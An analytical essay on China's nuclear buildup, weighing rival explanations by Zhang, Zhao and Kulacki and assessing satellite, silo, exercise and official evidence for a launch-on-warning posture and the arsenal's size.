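Zhang uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China's leaders have always sized the arsenal against whichever country they saw as the main adversary. After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, they redirected the missile programme and rushed one warhead into production before its proof test. In the 1980s, once the force could strike back at Soviet cities, China stopped building and stopped producing fissile material. It had almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States, but the United States was then a quasi-ally. After 2011 China came to see the United States as its main adversary, and the existing force no longer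 met the old standard of a reliable capacity to strike back. China worried chiefly about American missile defences and "counterforce" weapons, which are meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces.

This largely supports Kulacki, who had found the same fears among textbook authors. American officials may have added to those fears. Kulacki wrote in 2017 that American counterparts had told Chinese strategists in person that the United States would not rule out a preemptive strike at the start of a war. Zhang also thinks the extent of the buildup will depend heavily on which defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds. However, Kulacki had singled out US nuclear weapons policies as the most prominent external factor. In Zhang's account, the buildup began with a judgement about who the enemy was, and American alert levels and declarations seem to matter less than interceptors and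 precision weapons.

Zhao doubts that military threats were the main cause. American forces improved gradually and fairly openly, and China did not respond with a large expansion when Ronald Reagan launched his missile defence programme in 1983 or when George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. China's restraint in 1983 is easy to square with Zhang's theory, because the Soviet Union was the adversary then, but its restraint in 2002 is harder to explain. Zhao adds that silos are a less efficient answer to missile defences than options such as more manoeuvrable missiles. But Zhao accepts that silos may help against a disarming first strike, one of the two threats Zhang thinks China feared.

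Two of Zhao's other arguments are weaker. The first is that many Chinese experts could not see a military rationale for the buildup, but by Zhao's own account the authorities were keeping them uninformed. The second is that Beijing denied the buildup when it could have blamed Washington for it. Zhao suggests elsewhere that Beijing used the denials to deflect pressure and buy time, which it would have had equal reason to do if its motive was military.

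Xi's own words are better evidence. Sun Mingfu, a professor at the missile force's command college, wrote in an article that Xi told its officers in 2012 that nuclear weapons had a constant role in political, diplomatic and military struggles, in that order. Xi also praised Russia for putting its nuclear forces first while its economy declined. Kulacki appears to have used the same article as a source for Xi's assurance that nuclear policy had not changed, but Zhao reads it as a sign that China was considering important changes by 2014. In March 2021 Xi told the military to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrence. The party's plan a few months earlier had not included the word "accelerate", and Zhao connects its addition to worsening relations with the West.

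Zhao thinks Xi expects a larger arsenal to make Washington more accommodating in general, including on economic containment and the security of party rule. One of Kulacki's anecdotes fits this view better than it fits his argument about vulnerability, because it is at least partly about status. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a Chinese arms control expert told Kulacki in 2015 that colleagues were asking why the American president had a "nuclear football", the briefcase for ordering a nuclear launch, and China's president did not.

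If Zhao is right, Kulacki may still be correct about the main *external* factor, but his claim becomes much less useful. The United States would still be the outside power that Xi fears, but domestic changes mattered more. From outside, Xi most fears containment and regime change, which American restraint on missile defence would do little to address. Zhao still sees room for outside influence because China is probably deciding step by step, so engagement could have more effect than many analysts assume.

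Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, puts more emphasis on American nuclear policy as one source of widening "perception gaps". Chinese analysts judge a country's nuclear strategy by whether it uses nuclear weapons to address non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. They think the United States does both. Washington says it would use nuclear weapons first only in extreme circumstances, and regards limiting the damage from an enemy's retaliation as a rational aim, not as preparation for fighting a nuclear war. The sole-purpose declaration that Kulacki wanted would directly address the first Chinese concern if Beijing believed it.

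An American declaration of restraint might not reassure China. Tiedens (2026), in *Risks of Racing*, finds that domestic factors and long-standing distrust make Chinese threat perception "relatively inelastic", so American actions don't change it much. Tiedens studied reactions to a possible American buildup, so the finding doesn't show that restraint would fail. But a government that distrusts Washington that much would probably want more than a declaration.

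## Evidence from satellites, silos and exercises

When Kulacki's report came out, China had no strategic warning system, kept its warheads in storage, and relied on missiles that, according to a former designer, were not built to stay on alert. Since then, China has launched satellites that can probably detect a missile launch, built about 320 silos for faster missiles, and more than doubled its stock of warheads. Outsiders know this partly from commercial satellite images, which anyone can buy and check, and partly from American intelligence, which they mostly cannot verify.

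The main American statement is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), released on 23 December 2025. The Pentagon judged that China "probably made progress on its attempts to achieve" an early warning counterstrike capability in 2024, and expected it to keep refining the capability for the rest of the decade. This judgement is cautious and leaves open whether China would use the capability. The report covers events only up to early 2025. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although the last two both came out in the second half of December.

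### Satellites and radars

China describes the satellites as tests of communications technology but has published little else about them. The Pentagon thinks they carry infrared sensors, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and reported that China launched two more in 2024 and early 2025. Those launches probably brought the total to five, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the latest of the regular estimates that the Federation of American Scientists produces for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Cheng's count of three is consistent with this total because she took it from an article published in 2023, before the two later launches.

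China also has several large radars that can detect an incoming missile thousands of kilometres away. Cheng lists five sites, from Korla in the far west to Heilongjiang in the north-east. The Pentagon has compared the radars to those the United States uses for early warning. Radars detect an attack later than satellites do, but they can corroborate a satellite's alert and add information about the missile's path.

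None of this equipment is useful only for launching early. Kristensen and colleagues point out that China might also want it for missile defence.

### The silo fields

Non-governmental researchers, including the Federation's team, used commercial satellite images to reveal the three silo fields in 2021. Construction had begun in March 2020. Kristensen and colleagues count 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, all in the northern deserts. China designed the silos for solid-fuel missiles, which crews don't have to fuel before launch. It is also adding 30 silos for its older liquid-fuel missiles.

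A missile in a silo can't be hidden, so there is more to gain from launching it before an attack lands than from launching a mobile missile early. But there are other reasons to build silos. China's are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would probably need at least one warhead for each, including any that were empty. They are also beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which partly addresses the concern in the textbook about a conventional strike.

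The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had "likely loaded more than 100" of the silos. A year earlier it had said only that China had loaded some. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial companies and saw no widespread loading. Commercial satellites can miss things, so this doesn't show that the Pentagon is wrong. *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda 2026) suggests that the assessment may come mainly from human sources or intercepted signals. Still, outsiders have been unable to confirm that China has loaded this many silos, which is the claim that matters most for launch on warning.

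Kristensen and colleagues found more support for an American intelligence finding, reported in the press in early 2024, that corruption had left some silos with lids that didn't work properly. That April and May, they saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for crews to load missiles underneath, but they would have suited repairs to the lids. The Pentagon thought China had probably made the repairs, and that they would have improved the silos' readiness.

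### What the exercises show

Kristensen and colleagues, relying on written accounts, describe a November 2021 exercise in which a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered a "launch on the spot", and the battalion fired its simulated missile before the enemy's arrived. Kristensen and colleagues think this suggests the battalion was practicing launch on warning, although it is unclear from the accounts whether the battalion was nuclear or conventional.

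A conventional unit seems more likely. Chinese nuclear forces need a formal order from the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi controls the military, before they can launch. A nuclear commander who made the decision alone, with five minutes to go, would have broken the most important rule a nuclear unit has. The exercise could have assumed that the order had already arrived, but then the commander's initiative would have deserved little praise.

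The December 2024 launches are better evidence. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre into western China, which indicated that it could rapidly launch several missiles from silos. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that the Pentagon had reported a similar test in September 2023. A force that planned to launch on warning would have to practise this, but so might one that planned to wait for the first explosions and then fire its remaining missiles before a second wave arrived. The Pentagon has also reported exercises in which the Rocket Force received warning of a nuclear strike and responded by launching. These exercises would be the most direct evidence, but the Pentagon has released almost no details about them.

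Cheng also points to a September 2024 launch, in which China sent an unarmed missile about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific. She cites the analyst Decker Eveleth's suggestion that it may have simulated an early warning counterstrike. This seems doubtful, because the Pentagon identifies the missile as road-mobile and China notified several governments beforehand. A single launch from Hainan island would also be a poor rehearsal for launching all the missiles from silos in the desert.

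### How many minutes are left

The Pentagon's 2025 report gave the first public figures for the speed of China's warning system. Satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. It is unclear whether the three to four minutes start at launch or at detection. The calculation below uses the full four minutes and assumes they start at launch, which leaves China more time to respond.

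If the incoming missile's flight takes 30 minutes, 26 minutes remain after the alert. If sending the order and getting the missiles out of their silos takes two minutes, roughly what American missiles need, Chinese leaders have 24 minutes to decide. This is well above the Carnegie estimate of at most 15 minutes and the "couple of minutes of deliberation" that Kristensen once predicted in a passage Cheng quotes.

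But the leaders would have those 24 minutes only if they were willing to act on satellite data alone, which misled the Soviet system in 1983. Waiting for radar confirmation would leave them much less time. If the missile covers 10,000 kilometres in its 30 minutes, it travels about 330 kilometres a minute. Radar that first detects it 3,000 kilometres from its target would confirm the attack nine minutes before impact, leaving the leaders seven minutes to decide. Detection at 5,000 kilometres would leave them 13. The Pentagon gives the radar's range only as "thousands of kilometers", so the leaders could have less than seven minutes or more than 13.

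Kristensen and colleagues cite an American intelligence assessment of a test in which a Chinese glide vehicle flew about 2,100 kilometres in around 12 minutes, a realistic figure for a shorter flight. An American weapon fired at China from nearby would fly somewhat differently, but China would have similarly little time to respond.

| | 30-minute flight | 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Time left when the alert arrives | 26 minutes | 8 minutes |
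| Time to decide on the satellite alert alone | 24 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to decide after radar confirmation | 7 minutes, if the radar sees the missile at 3,000 km | 6 minutes at most |

In the short case, the radar might detect the weapon soon after launch, so confirmation would take less time, but officers would still have to assess the alert, reach Xi and explain it to him within six minutes. A glider that flew low would stay below the radar's horizon for longer and leave them even less time. The Hami silos are roughly 2,000 kilometres from the nearest coast, so a weapon with this range would threaten Beijing more than it would threaten the silos. The attack that leaves the least time to respond may therefore be one aimed at the people who have to give the order.

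Analysts disagree about whether China would require two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Korda thinks that, if the Pentagon's description is accurate, the Chinese system appears to have this requirement, as the American and Russian systems do. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, argue that China probably has no such firm rule. They found Chinese researchers, including some connected to the missile test complex at Korla, trying to merge data from several sensors into a single assessment. Merging the data is faster, but it can make it harder to tell whether two sensors detected the attack independently. They also found that an official at a Rocket Force research academy had won praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

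The table shows why a Chinese planner might be tempted to skip the second check. Otherwise, the evidence that China has no rule requiring that check is weak. It rests largely on how little Chinese authors have published about political safeguards, and a government that restricts writing about nuclear weapons could easily have such a rule without letting anyone discuss it. Richter and Tom say it is difficult to be highly confident about this. They also cite work from the Air Force Early Warning Academy on what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, so at least some Chinese engineers take the problem seriously.

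### Sensors, mated warheads and policy

Having warning sensors, keeping warheads mated to missiles, and having a policy of launching on warning are three separate things, though discussions of China's alert status often conflate them. A country needs the sensors and the mated warheads before it can launch on warning, but it can have both without intending to do so.

China now has the sensors needed for launch on warning, though how well they work is uncertain. The evidence that it keeps warheads on its missiles is weaker. Kristensen and colleagues believe that China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers. They think crews may mount warheads on a few land-based missiles during exercises, but are not certain. Some American officials have told them that submarines on patrol carry nuclear warheads, but they have no confirmation of this.

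Cheng counts the mating of warheads to missiles among the practices that are changing, citing a 2024 estimate from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of about 24 mated warheads. Kristensen and Korda wrote the chapter she cites, so the estimate is not independent of their later, more hesitant view. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that some Rocket Force units were at heightened readiness while others kept launchers, missiles and warheads apart. The units at heightened readiness might have mated warheads, or they might only be able to mate them quickly.

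If the warheads are in storage when the alert arrives, even 24 minutes is probably not enough. China could launch on warning only if it had already mated them to their missiles, presumably as a crisis grew. The silo fields may make this easier, because Kristensen and colleagues have seen underground facilities at Yumen and Hami that could store warheads. Tunnelling at Yumen was still going on in March 2026.

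Xi also has a reason to keep the warheads in storage. His anti-corruption campaign has removed two Rocket Force commanders and many other senior officers, and in 2023 he gave the force's top two posts to men from the navy and the air force. Kristensen and colleagues think a leader who doubts his officers is unlikely to hand them nuclear warheads in normal times. This is an inference about Xi's state of mind, but a reasonable one.

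Cheng concludes that China is "likely adopting" an early warning counterstrike posture, with a portion of its silos on alert. She found all four indicators she looked for: satellites, radars, research by Rocket Force engineers, and the placing of silos on higher alert. The last would be the strongest evidence, but her source for it is a 2024 assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency that China was integrating its newer silos into such a posture. The other three would look the same whether China had decided to launch on warning or only wanted the ability to do so.

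Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, found that China had the three elements of a "rudimentary" launch-on-warning posture: warning systems, forces that could launch at short notice, and a command structure fast enough to connect them. But they judged that China's military did not appear to have adopted that posture.

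Kristensen and colleagues are even more sceptical, writing that these developments are not necessarily evidence of a formal change. They cite a 2023 article by Taylor Fravel, Henrik Stålhane Hiim and Magnus Langset Trøan. China might want to disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis without firing first or on warning, they write, and it could also keep its present strategy even with many new silos and better sensors. But they think it reasonable to assume that China would want a posture similar to that of the United States and Russia, both of which can launch before an attack lands.

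No one in this debate claims that China has announced a launch-on-warning policy or denies that it has been building the means to carry one out. Cheng infers from those means that China intends to have the option, while the others want more evidence. Her inference seems right for a crisis, because it is hard to see why China would practise firing salvos and build this warning network if it had ruled the option out. There is much less reason to believe that Chinese missiles stand ready, with warheads mounted, on an ordinary day.

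### Beijing's account

The Chinese government has never said that it is adopting launch on warning. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), a white paper released in November, repeats almost the same list of improvements as the government's 2015 white paper, including early warning and rapid response. Liang observes that this does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. The list is also older than the silo fields. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Rust (2025) comments that more detail was never likely.

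The government was a little more specific in April 2026, in its report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) says that Chinese nuclear forces keep "a moderate level of alert under normal circumstances". It says that the Central Military Commission orders a higher level if the country comes under nuclear threat, and that the country strikes back if it "suffers a nuclear attack".

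The "moderate" alert in the official statement is lower than the "relatively high" peacetime alert in the 2020 military textbook. An official statement should count for more than a textbook, although Beijing has obvious reasons to prefer the milder word. The rest of the description fits a force that mates warheads to missiles only in a crisis. "Suffers" most naturally means that the attack has already landed, but a government that shared the 2013 textbook's view of no first use could use it while enemy missiles were still in the air.

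Beijing has barely acknowledged the silo fields. It may have come closest at a military parade in September 2025, where a vehicle carried a missile canister marked "DF-31BJ". Korda thinks the J probably stands for *jing*, or "well", the Chinese military's word for a silo.

### The size of the arsenal

According to Zhang, China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has an estimated 620 today. The Pentagon's figures show even faster growth, from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024, mostly because its starting estimate was lower. This growth is evidence against Kulacki's guess that the military favoured early warning because a larger arsenal would do too much diplomatic harm, since the arsenal should then have stayed small.

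These estimates are not fully independent. Kristensen and colleagues also arrive at about 620, but they can't get above 600 from the forces they can see unless they assign as many as 160 warheads to the new silos, whose loading they have been unable to confirm. If the Pentagon is wrong about the silos, the total could be well under 600, though it would still be far larger than in 2016.

The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, though it noticed slower production in 2024. Going from 620 to 1,000 in four years would take about 95 new warheads a year, roughly twice the average since 2019. Past American forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, which was far too many. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the stockpile to take a decade to double, but it grew faster.

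China's nuclear arsenal remains far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, which have about 3,700 and 4,300 warheads, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026) cites Christopher Yeaw as saying the United States believes China could reach "parity" in as little as four or five years. If that means matching total warheads, China would have to build more than 600 a year.

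Diplomatic damage did not stop the growth of China's arsenal, but it may have affected how the government talks about that growth. The government still describes the arsenal as the "minimum" its security requires, without giving a number, and told the treaty conference that it had always shown the utmost restraint. It would have less reason to say these things if it did not care about foreign opinion.

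China also built the warning system and the larger arsenal together, whereas Kulacki's explanation treated one as a substitute for the other. A larger force should make early launch less necessary. The Pentagon estimates that China has about 400 intercontinental missiles. If China waited out an attack, 400 missiles with one warhead each would still land 20 warheads at the loss rates in the earlier invented example, compared with three for the original 60. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal could make Chinese leaders less worried about its survival, and so less likely to overreact.
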